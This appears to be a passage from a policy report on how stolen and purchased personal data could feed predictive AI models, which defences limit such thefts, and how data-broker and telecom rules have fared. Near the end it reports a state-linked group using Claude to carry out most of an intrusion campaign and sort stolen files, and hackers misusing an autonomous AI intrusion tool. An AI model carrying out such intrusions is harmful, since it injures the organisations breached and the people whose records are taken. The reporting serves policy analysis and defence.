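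The researchers turned each life into a kind of text. A job in archiving and copying became the word POS_9210, and income became one of 100 words for different levels of pay. They trained the model to fill in hidden words, as developers do with ordinary language, and to recognise whether events were in the right order. The model also learned the correct order of all 100 income words from the patterns in people's lives, though the researchers had not given it that order.

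Then they trained it on people aged 35 to 55, an age group with few deaths, to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than older methods. The deaths it rated least likely included two accidents, a brain cancer and a heart attack. The model also predicted how people had answered four personality questions, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It did better than a simpler neural network on all four, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

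Savcisens and colleagues warned against assuming the results would hold in other countries. To build an American version, a developer would need dated events for the same people over many years, with consistent codes for jobs and illnesses. Denmark can connect such records because every resident has a personal number. The developer would also need to know what later happened to some of those people, since a model can't learn to predict an outcome without examples of it.

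Most of the stolen American files don't meet these requirements, because they mainly identify people rather than record events in their lives. The security-clearance questionnaires come closer because they list past jobs and addresses with dates. But people who apply for clearances differ from other Americans, and the questionnaires contain nothing about applicants' lives after they were submitted.

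Newer models have made some of this easier. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes turning records on 6.9 million Swedes into sentences and using language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to predict who would move house. Writing the records as sentences helped with codes that had changed over the years, and it might also help someone combine stolen files in different formats. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on survey data about people's lives. Such a model has already been trained on text about things like nurses and mortgages, so it may transfer between countries better than one with an invented vocabulary, though neither paper establishes this.

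Computing power is hardly an obstacle to training models on personal data. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) presents a model that generates work and income histories. Training it took 210 hours on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The best evidence on whether more records lead to better predictions comes from the Netherlands. In a competition described by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams had survey answers, and others had government registers with about four million people in the training set. The organisers scored them by F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

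F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Approach | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, family situation and education only | Registers | 0.19 |
| Model of the life2vec type | Registers | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Registers | 0.57 |
| Best model, built from decision trees | Registers | 0.59 |
| People's stated plans to have children only | Survey | 0.64 |
| Best model, built from decision trees | Survey | 0.76 |

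The winning register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it flagged had one. The newest methods did slightly worse than decision trees, an older technique. The best survey model was trained on roughly a thousand people but outperformed a register model trained on four million. This was partly because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the researchers compared the two winning models on the same people, the register model still did not predict better.

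The researchers learned more from asking people about their plans than from decades of official records. An intelligence service can't easily survey the diplomats it wants to understand, and a stolen credit file does not record their intentions.

Sivak and colleagues also found that adding records brought only marginal gains after about 100,000 people. If that holds for other predictions, stealing 150 million files instead of 100,000 does little to help a thief train a model. Every extra file is still useful for looking up particular people, because it could be about someone the thief is interested in.

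That limit may be much higher for rare traits. About 15% of the people in the Dutch registers had a child, so a sample of 100,000 contains about 15,000 examples. If one person in 20,000 is a covert intelligence officer, as in the earlier airport example, a sample of that size contains only five. A larger file would include more officers, but the service could use only those it had already identified as examples.

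China holds records on its own population of about 1.4 billion, which would be suitable for training a model of Chinese lives. Foreign records add information that the Chinese records lack, such as how American careers, debts and medical costs usually develop. 100,000 foreign files may be enough to predict many outcomes.

### Health records and genomes

Health records can train models to spot disease, predict how patients will respond to treatment, and choose drugs to test. In 2024 a criminal group stole files on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States. Some of the files included diagnoses and test results. No government has publicly linked the theft to a foreign state. The data would be more useful for training than a credit file, but insurance claims are a more reliable record of what a doctor charged for than of whether the patient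 got better.

Thefts of genetic data have yielded less than headlines suggested. In 2023 hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at the DNA-testing company 23andMe. They then used a feature that helps customers find relatives to copy details about 6.9 million people. For most of those people, the hackers got names, family connections and estimates of ancestry, but not their DNA results.

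Commercial tests can supply actual DNA. Reuters reported in 2021 that more than eight million women worldwide had taken prenatal tests made by BGI, a Chinese genetics company, and that BGI used data from the tests to study populations. BGI said it had never given such data to the Chinese authorities for national security purposes, and Reuters found no evidence that the company had broken privacy agreements. The women had consented to a medical test, but few are likely to have expected their samples to be used for research in China.

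Research partnerships are a third source. UK Biobank, a British research project, lets approved scientists study the genomes and health records of about half a million volunteers. This data is far better for training than a stolen list of DNA results because it links each genome to the person's health history.

How much another genome helps a model depends on the task. Any two people have the same letter at about 999 of every 1,000 positions in their DNA, so a general model of DNA gains little from one more human. Evo 2, a general model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from species across the tree of life. Foreign data matters more for predicting disease, which depends on the small differences between people. Risk scores based on Europeans' genomes work less well for East Asians, so a Chinese company would do better with Chinese data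 for patients in China but would need European data to sell such a test in Europe.

Edward You, a former FBI agent who testified at the Commission's April hearing, argues in *Prepared Statement of Edward H. You* (2026) that some biological data may be more useful than genomes, such as clinical trial results, patients' responses to treatment, and records of how companies manufacture advanced therapies. One of his examples is CAR-T, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. China runs many CAR-T trials, and each gives its developers data for improving the next treatment.

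You says China gains access to American biological data through research collaborations, business deals and clinical trials, which are "often lawful and mutually beneficial". His statement doesn't discuss hacking. He worries that the benefits may become lopsided over time, because whoever collects and combines the most clinical data can improve treatments fastest.

His evidence also supports a more sceptical view. You attributes the rise in Chinese drug development to investment and to regulatory reforms that made it easier to move drugs from the laboratory to patients. He gives no example of a Chinese drug or AI model that depended on American patients' data. The Chinese trials he describes also produce data that Chinese companies own from the start. Lawful access may well have helped these companies, but his statement does not show how much, or give any reason to think that hacked records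 contributed.

### Is personal data a national advantage?

The investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* popularised the idea that China's hundreds of millions of smartphone users made it the Saudi Arabia of data. On that view, a country increases its lead by adding stolen foreign records to its own data, whatever the records contain.

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 study by Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn at Georgetown's CSET, challenged the comparison of data to oil in the case of military AI. Barrels of oil are interchangeable, but shopping records can't replace sonar recordings in training a model to recognise submarines. The total amount of data each country holds is therefore a poor guide to which has the better military AI. It matters more whether the data suits the task and whether the armed forces can label and share it.

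Six years later, the USCC brief reached a compatible conclusion about commercial AI: public text now gives developers little competitive advantage, while industrial records, private databases and machine data remain scarce. China has opened state-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere where people teach robots to move, because nobody can download that data from the web. Luong makes the related argument that Chinese companies can use cheap open-weight models in factories, collect data on how they perform, and use it to improve the next version.

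Scarcity alone doesn't make data useful for training. A credit agency's files are a private database that no web crawler can reach, as a defender of Lee's view could point out, but the stolen Equifax records contain almost nothing that would help a robot pick up a box or a chatbot write better code. They could help a lender predict defaults if they included full repayment histories, but the hackers are not known to have taken those for most victims.

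The staff brief was about China's commercial data economy and did not assess stolen files. If its argument also holds for stolen data, a thief who wanted to help Chinese AI developers would do better to take a factory's sensor logs or the results of an unpublished drug trial than the names and birth dates of half a country's population. You recommends that Congress broaden its definition of strategically important biological data to include clinical outcomes, manufacturing processes and agricultural data, much of which contains no personal information.

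## Which defences reduce the harm, before and after a theft?

Most defences work regardless of what the thief wants the data for. An organisation can collect less data, protect what it stores, keep it from being sold and try to detect a theft early. After a theft, it can only make the stolen copy less useful.

The table shows how the main defences might have affected five of the losses described earlier if the organisation had used each one properly. The entries are judgements based on public accounts of the intrusions.

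| Defence | Personnel Management | Equifax | Marriott | Salt Typhoon | Pentagon, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old records or moving them offline | Much smaller loss | Slightly smaller loss | Smaller loss | Fewer old call records lost | Smaller loss |
| Encryption with keys held elsewhere | Little effect | Some effect | Fewer readable passport numbers | Little effect on call records | Probably a much smaller loss |
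| Installing published fixes | Little effect | Would have blocked the way in | Unknown | Would have blocked many entries | Unknown |
| A second proof of identity at login | Might have stopped it | Little effect | Might have slowed it | Would have blocked some entries | Unknown |
| Separate databases, limits on bulk queries | Smaller loss | Much smaller loss | Smaller loss | Some effect | Some effect |
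| Noticing the intruder within a month | Would probably have saved the files | Smaller loss | Much smaller loss | Much smaller loss | Much smaller loss |
| Banning sales to hostile states | None | None | None | None | None |

### Keeping less

The Office of Personnel Management said in 2015 that the theft had probably affected anyone who had gone through one of its background checks since 2000. An agency that rechecks its staff every few years needs their previous files, but not 15 years of them on a connected system. If applicants had been spread evenly over those years and only the latest five years had been online, the hackers would have got the files of about 6.6 million applicants instead of 19.7 million.

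Almost one in ten of the people in the exposed Pentagon files was dead. The department may need some of those records to pay survivors' pensions, but it doesn't need to keep them on a file-transfer system. Automatically deleting files after two weeks would have removed the backlog, but it would have protected new files less, because an intruder who stays for nine months can copy each one as it arrives.

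US rules require phone companies to keep billing records of long-distance calls for 18 months, and police use old call records in investigations. A carrier that keeps these records for several years could delete the older ones, leaving less for a hacker to steal.

### Protecting what stays

Equifax and many of Salt Typhoon's victims had not installed fixes that were already public. The intruders at the Office of Personnel Management instead used a contractor's stolen login. The House staff report on that theft argued that the agency could have prevented or greatly limited it by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, when it found the first intruder in 2014.

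Encryption would have done little there, because the system decrypts files for anyone who logs in with a valid account. Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, gave Congress this explanation in June 2015. Encryption helps most when a thief can copy a file but can't get the key. If the Pentagon had encrypted each file on its file-sharing system so that only the recipient's computer could open it, the intruders would have found nothing readable.

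Marriott's account of its own encryption was partly wrong. The company said in 2019 that about 20 million of the stolen passport numbers were encrypted and that it had no evidence the hackers had the key. In 2024 it admitted that it had instead protected some of them with SHA-1, a hash function that turns a number into a scrambled string without using a key. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can run all of them through SHA-1 in about a second to find the match. Unless the company had mixed a secret value into each number, the hashing gave almost no protection.

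Splitting up databases limits what one break-in can reach. At Equifax, the hackers found a file of unencrypted passwords and used them to open 48 unrelated databases. A limit on queries would have helped too. If each account could open only 500 consumer files a day, a thief with one stolen account would need about 800 years to copy 147 million files, and a thief with 100 accounts would need about eight. The limit has to apply inside the database, because a hacker who gets past the website can query the database directly. Some programs, such as nightly backups, need every record, so their accounts need stricter protection than other accounts.

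### Encrypted data that a thief may read later

Data crossing the internet is usually encrypted, but a spy can record it and try to decrypt it later. Two computers first use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything else with that key. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. If a spy has recorded the whole exchange, a large enough quantum computer could work out the key from the first part and decrypt the rest.

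The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether this matters for a given kind of data. It is already at risk if:

years it must stay secret + years until its holder changes the encryption > years until someone can break the old encryption

If a hospital needs five years to change its systems and a capable quantum computer is 15 years away, a diagnosis that should stay secret for 40 years is already at risk, because five plus 40 is more than 15. A phone number that its owner will give up in three years is not at risk, because the total is only eight years.

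Nobody knows the last number in the formula, but estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking 2048-bit RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million.

The replacement is encryption that quantum computers are not expected to break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for it in August 2024, and a draft plan later that year would end the use of the old methods by 2035. Web browsers adopted it quickly, and by late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, used quantum-resistant key exchange. Old routers, medical devices and companies' internal systems will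 take much longer to upgrade, and no upgrade protects traffic that a spy has already recorded.

Mathematical advances could expose recorded traffic without any quantum computer. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, mathematicians at KU Leuven, broke SIKE, a method designed to resist quantum computers that the US institute was still considering as a standard. Their program recovered a key from the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had recorded traffic protected only by that version could then have read it. Many systems now combine an old and a new method, so that an attacker has to break both.

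Quantum-resistant encryption would not have changed any of the five cases in the table. As far as is known, the hackers got the data by logging in, taking unencrypted files or controlling the equipment that handled it.

### Phone networks

End-to-end encryption keeps the decryption keys on users' phones, so a hacker inside a phone carrier's network can copy a message but not read it. In December 2024, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted apps, although the FBI had complained for years that such apps also keep investigators out.

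Encryption does not remove call records. An ordinary phone call always creates one, because the carrier has to know where to send the call. If two people call each other through an app, the carrier sees only that their phones connected to the app's servers, although the app's owner may keep a record of who called whom. The carrier still knows which masts the phones were near. Protecting that information therefore depends mainly on how well the carrier guards its network.

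The US government briefly made this a legal duty. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, ruled that carriers must secure their networks against unlawful access. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law under which carriers must make court-approved wiretaps possible. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that communications are intercepted on their switching premises only with lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty if it kept default passwords, allowed logins without a second proof of identity, or ignored known flaws.

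An accompanying proposal would have required a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, to write and maintain security plans. Companies would have had to attest to their plans every year, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025).

Under new leadership, the FCC withdrew both on 20 November 2025 by two votes to one. The majority gave its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). It argued that courts have read "interception" as capturing communications while they travel, whereas the January ruling also covered stored data. It also argued that the 1994 law concerned switching premises, but the ruling covered a carrier's whole business. Finally, it said that the FCC could enforce the law only through rules adopted after public comment, and the FCC had sought none.

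The FCC's practical objection was that the ruling imposed the same requirements on every carrier without specifying which weaknesses to fix first. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to install fixes faster, tighten access and cut unnecessary connections. Their trade associations, which had petitioned for the withdrawal, welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) because it preserved their "agility".

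In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez called this "governing by hope rather than by duty". The majority had listed securities and state laws that already required carriers to manage cyber risk. She replied that those laws had not fixed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. She had also offered to rewrite the requirements with public comment, which would have dealt with the complaint about procedure, but the majority declined.

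The procedural objection is reasonable, and a court might have accepted it. The argument about stored data is less convincing, because section 105 also covers access to "call-identifying information", which makes up much of a call record. The practical objection is the weakest. By the FCC's own account, the hackers used publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", the kind of problem the January ruling required carriers to fix.

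Voluntary promises might achieve the same thing, but outsiders can't check whether carriers keep them. Gomez told CyberScoop that she had seen no robust discussions with the companies over the previous year. Joseph Lin favoured binding rules in his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He wanted carriers to divide up their networks, keep logs and submit to independent testing. Testing would be useful under either approach because it would show whether carriers have made the promised fixes.

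### Stopping the sale

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since 8 April 2025, limits deals that would give access to Americans' personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, or companies and people under their control. The department's *Data Security* page describes the rules as "effectively export controls". The rules ban data brokers from selling the data to these buyers, but allow some other deals, such as hiring a Chinese software supplier, if the American company meets CISA's security requirements.

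The program applies only above a certain volume of data, except when the data is government-related. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* lists the thresholds.

| Kind of data | Program applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
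| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Ordinary identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |
| Government-related data | Any amount |

Removing the names or encrypting the data makes no difference to these limits. This is sensible, given how easily location trails identify people.

Sellers can't avoid the thresholds by splitting up an order, because they must add together everything they have provided to the same foreign buyer over 12 months, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *DOJ Regulations Regarding Bulk U.S. Sensitive Data*. But each seller counts separately. A Chinese company could buy 10,000 health records from each of 20 brokers and end up with 200,000, although no broker had exceeded the threshold. The program also bans deliberate evasion, but to prove it, investigators would have to discover all 20 sales and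 show that they were part of a plan.

A second law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, bars data brokers from giving any amount of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or entities they control. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the act took effect on 24 June 2024 and defines a broker as a company that passes on data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The act therefore does not cover a fitness app that sells its own users' locations, though the Data Security Program could still apply.

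Before either law, foreign buyers could get this data easily. In 2023 researchers at Duke University posed as international customers and approached American brokers that advertised data on serving troops. They bought information on nearly 30,000 service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives, at 12 to 32 cents a record (Licata 2026, *Closing the Front Door*). At those prices, 30,000 records would cost $3,600 to $9,600. The files included home addresses, health conditions, religion and finances. The researchers could also select people living near particular bases, such as Fort Bragg.

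Such a sale to a Chinese buyer should now be illegal however few records it includes, because data that a broker markets as information about military personnel counts as government-related. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test under the new rules, so we have no direct evidence of whether brokers now refuse such customers.

The available signs are not encouraging. In March 2026, *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California*, by the privacy group EPIC, counted 33 brokers that had told California they sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in 2025. The state uses this term for the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and for companies based there. Seven of the brokers later said their entries were wrong. Of the other 26, three had reported collecting precise location data. The register doesn't show what each broker sold,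 how much or to whom, so some entries may involve nothing more sensitive than business contacts. EPIC points out that brokers can also fail to report real sales.

In response to a separate question about AI on California's register, more than 30 brokers said they had sold data to developers of generative AI, according to Stanford HAI, whose researchers found the disclosures far from complete. These sales are lawful, but they are hardly better documented than the trade in stolen data that officials fear.

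Purchased data may already have put American troops in danger. In April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed several threat reports about adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel in the Persian Gulf. It did not say that any attack had depended on such data.

Enforcement has been light. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the 2024 act, sent warning letters to 13 unnamed brokers that offered information on people's military status, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026). The letters carried no penalty. Licata, who used to help run the Data Security Program, wrote in August that it had been "largely inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025, and called for its first civil enforcement action. The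 administration requested no money for the program in its 2027 budget, although the department had estimated that it would cost about $15 million a year to run.

Licata is obviously attached to the program, but EPIC independently described its staff as "gutted". Licata and Lin both want Congress to write the program into law, because it rests on an executive order that any president can revoke.

Licata argues that privacy law can't stop foreign governments from buying personal data, because one soldier opting out doesn't stop a buyer who wants 30,000 soldiers' records. California has tried to make opting out easier by requiring data brokers to act on deletion requests from 1 August 2026, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). But if a tenth of the people in a file use this right, the other nine-tenths remain, so Licata is right about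 laws that rely on individual choice. The objection doesn't apply to a law that stops companies from collecting the data, which the privacy group EPIC favours because foreign governments would then have nothing to buy.

Limits on collection would also help against theft, unlike rules on sales such as the Justice Department's licensing requirements, which hackers can ignore. In January 2025 the owner of Gravy Analytics, an American location-data broker, disclosed that someone had broken into its cloud storage, and samples of the company's data appeared online. A strict ban on selling to China would not have removed any of that data from the company's servers.

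### Noticing a theft in progress

According to the House staff report, the hackers in the Office of Personnel Management's network copied the background files in July and August 2014, other personnel records that December and the fingerprints in March 2015. Finding the hackers in autumn 2014 would have prevented the theft of the fingerprints, though not of the background files.

Abnormally large transfers set off the usual alarm, so a patient thief can avoid it by copying data slowly. Suppose 147 million records take up one kilobyte each, or 147 gigabytes in total, and the alarm sounds above one gigabyte a day. A thief who stays just under the limit would need about 147 days to copy everything. The Equifax hackers had 76 days, so at that rate they would have got about half the records. The Pentagon's intruders had nine months, which would have been long enough to copy them all.

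Planted records can detect a thief who copies data slowly. A defender adds invented people to the database, and since no employee has a reason to open their files, a single query for one of them is suspicious. If each invented person has a working email address that appears nowhere else, a message to that address shows that someone has the data, and possibly which copy leaked. The email addresses would not catch an intelligence service that reads the file without contacting anyone.

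### After the files are gone

Telling people exactly what the thieves took is cheap and helps them recognise fraud. Someone who knows that criminals or spies have their loan balance is less likely to believe that a caller who quotes it is from the bank. Vague notices help much less, and most people whose call records Salt Typhoon took apparently received no notice at all.

Victims are usually offered credit monitoring. The US government bought it for the people in the background files, initially for about $133 million, and Congress later extended the cover until 2026. Freezing a credit file, which is free in the United States, protects better against fraud because lenders can't see the file and will usually refuse the loan. Neither measure stops a state from using the stolen data for espionage.

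Organisations can also stop accepting personal details that may have been stolen as proof of identity. A bank can't replace a customer's birth date as it would a stolen card number, but it can refuse to open an account for someone who provides only a birth date and a Social Security number. This makes details stolen in the past less useful to fraudsters, though an intelligence service can still use the Social Security numbers to link records about the same person.

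Intelligence agencies can move exposed staff, as the CIA reportedly did in Beijing. This protects the officers but removes people with years of language training from the places where they were useful. An agency can move a few hundred people but not 21.5 million, so it has to guess whom the thief will look up first.

Stolen fingerprints are the hardest loss to repair because they cannot be replaced. The Office of Personnel Management said in September 2015 that experts considered the scope for misusing them limited, but that it could grow as technology changed. An intelligence officer whose prints were stolen can still travel under their real name, but using a false one becomes dangerous at any border that scans fingerprints and shares the results with the state that stole them. The only complete remedy is to recruit new officers whose prints were never in the stolen files, which takes years.

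Some defenders have tried to make stolen data less useful by mixing in false information. During the 2017 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign said it had filled fake email accounts with false documents to slow down hackers. Hackers still leaked thousands of the campaign's emails, and nobody has measured how much the decoys slowed them down.

A false personnel record works only if other records support it. If an agency invents 500 intelligence officers to hide 500 real ones, half the names on a thief's list will be wrong. But an invented officer with no credit file, health insurance or hotel bookings would stand out to a state that holds such records, much as a supposed diplomat with no personnel file did. Each further dataset the state steals makes the false identities harder to maintain. The agency must also keep the false entries out of its own payroll and ensure that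 they don't resemble a real person, who could end up under surveillance.

### Fair espionage and the limits of deterrence

Two men who had headed American intelligence agencies and run large collection programmes saw little to condemn in the Office of Personnel Management theft. Michael Hayden said in 2015 that he would have taken the equivalent Chinese files without hesitation. He considered the records a legitimate target and the theft a case of "shame on us" for failing to protect them. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, astonished Senator John McCain by warning senators that people in glass houses should be careful about throwing stones, a reference to the spying that both countries do.

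No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, though the way a state carries it out might. Some governments, including France's, hold that hacking into another country's systems can violate its sovereignty, but Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that hacking can break. Almost every country makes foreign spying a crime under its own law, so a Chinese intelligence officer can break American law while doing work that is lawful in China.

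The United States has instead sought limits on commercial theft. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement left out espionage for government purposes, so it did not cover personnel files. The Equifax theft is harder to classify. Prosecutors treated the company's compiled data as a trade secret, which let them charge the PLA officers with economic espionage, but a spy agency might want the same data only to identify people.

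It is unclear how much the 2015 agreement achieved. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply by 2016, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces or better concealment could also explain the fall.

Hayden's position makes it hard to deter these thefts with threats. A government that wants to keep stealing foreign personnel files can't credibly threaten severe punishment for the same act, and Beijing knows this. Washington is also in a weak position to insist that taking the credit records of half a population is different from taking files on government employees, because the NSA collected the phone locations of ordinary foreigners on a vast scale. The distinction still matters morally, since most people in the Equifax files had nothing to do with national security.

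Lin instead recommends a standing campaign to disrupt Chinese hackers' infrastructure, and sanctioning and prosecuting the contractors that work for the state. He wants to make it "commercially dangerous" to take part in the business. His company sells hacking tools to the US government, so he would benefit from the disruption campaign, and he doesn't estimate how much theft the plan would prevent. China could respond with similar measures, as it did when police in Harbin named three alleged American agents.

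There is a better case for pursuing contractors than for charging military officers, because PLA officers rarely need to visit a country that would arrest them, whereas employees of private companies take holidays and attend conferences abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at Milan's airport at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for the MSS while he worked for a Shanghai company. One arrest will not stop contractors from hacking for the state, but it gives others a reason to avoid travelling abroad or to ask for more money.

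## What follows for AI security policy?

Arresting contractors may make hackers more expensive to hire, but AI lets each hacker do more. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each campaign. Claude also sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

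If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could attempt five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain is probably smaller, because somebody has to check the results. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public.

Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, so its account of their activity is fairly strong evidence. It published little evidence that the Chinese state was behind the activity, and it did not name the victims. Its report is still the clearest public account of hackers linked to China using AI on stolen files. The hackers used Claude to sort the files, and Anthropic did not report that anyone had trained a model on them.

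Andrew Lohn wrote in his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that the hackers in this case had used "the same boring old tools and techniques", but that AI let them try many approaches (Lohn, 2026). In April 2026 he still considered the danger of a large boost to Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized", though it became less hypothetical later that year.

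### ARTEX

ARTEX is free software that directs AI agents through an intrusion with little human help. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 so that organisations could test their own defences. Hackers were misusing it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), and some went from choosing a target to controlling a privileged account in under three hours. In the largest theft of personal data that the FBI describes, criminals seeking money took information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

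On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX against three American government systems. Officials were more confident of this than they had been in November, but none of the agencies involved had publicly said who was responsible, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang accused unnamed parties of using cybersecurity to smear China.

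The CIA and other spy agencies used one of the systems to analyse public and purchased information. The system was unclassified, though some headlines called it classified. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the exposure was limited, but a security adviser quoted in the same article said an intruder could learn what American analysts were searching for.

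The second system was the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to look up warrants, fugitives and missing people. The FBI did not comment, but President Trump said he had been briefed on the breach and called it "not good" (Greig, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, 2026). The breach could affect anyone who has been arrested or reported missing (Sabin, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*, 2026). This breach is separate from the theft of FBI staff data two months earlier. A foreign service could use such a database to check whether American police were looking for one of its agents.

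The third victim was the Agriculture Department, where hackers reportedly reached a system for paying farmers. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal email confirmed a security incident, but that it was unclear whether any data had left the network.

The breaches are well supported, but the link to China and to ARTEX comes from unnamed officials. No public account shows that the hackers copied personal records from any of the three systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said on 30 November that it had dealt with "numerous incidents" involving tools like ARTEX, some at federal agencies, but it did not blame any country.

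ARTEX may also be poorly suited to the largest thefts. Joseph Lin, whose company makes hacking tools for the US government, said that users gain speed but lose stealth and depth, as Constantin reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026). The hackers at Starwood stayed hidden for four years, which would be harder with a tool that is easier to detect. A fast tool is more of a threat to small organisations such as clinics, whose patient records may not have been worth a week of a skilled hacker's time but may be worth an hour of computer time.

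### What AI services know about their users

A chat log contains what a person typed, the documents they uploaded, and usually the time and the account or internet address they used. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and quarrels at work, so a long log may contain information that would otherwise be spread across the records of a hospital, a bank and a lawyer's office. An intelligence service would not need to link this information, because it is already in one account.

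Many assistants also have a memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. A memory might record that someone has a daughter with asthma, works on radar and is behind on the mortgage. The user has then helped to write a short profile that is more current than a stolen personnel file.

Lohn was especially concerned about "memory palaces", open-source systems that store people's conversations with AI word for word and sort them by subject. He warned that the data is easy to steal and could help someone coerce its owner. Companies create a similar risk when they digitize their working routines for AI agents. Someone who steals the plans for a chipmaking machine still lacks the engineers' experience of repairing it, but that experience may soon be stored in files that can also be stolen.

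Regulators have looked most closely at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025. That month Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In April South Korea's privacy regulator found that the app had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The prompts went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending the prompts.

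In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful, because the company had not shown that Germans' data was adequately protected in China. These findings show where the data went, but not that the Chinese state read it. An unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence.

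A state might not have needed to ask DeepSeek for its users' chats. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company, and it is not known whether anyone else had found it.

American companies are also attractive targets. Their security is usually measured on a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024 for how well a developer protects its model weights. A company at level 3 should withstand criminal gangs and many dishonest employees. A company needs level 4 to withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 to withstand their highest-priority ones.

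In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the leading American developers were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and that the company keeps some security measures secret so attackers can't plan around them. Both points are fair, but they mean that customers have no independent assessment based on inside access.

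Even an accurate rating would be a poor guide to how safe users' chats are. A company can isolate its weights from most of its staff and systems, but its service has to fetch a user's past conversations whenever that user returns. Deleting old chats would reduce the risk, but a company cannot always do so. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order stayed in force until September.

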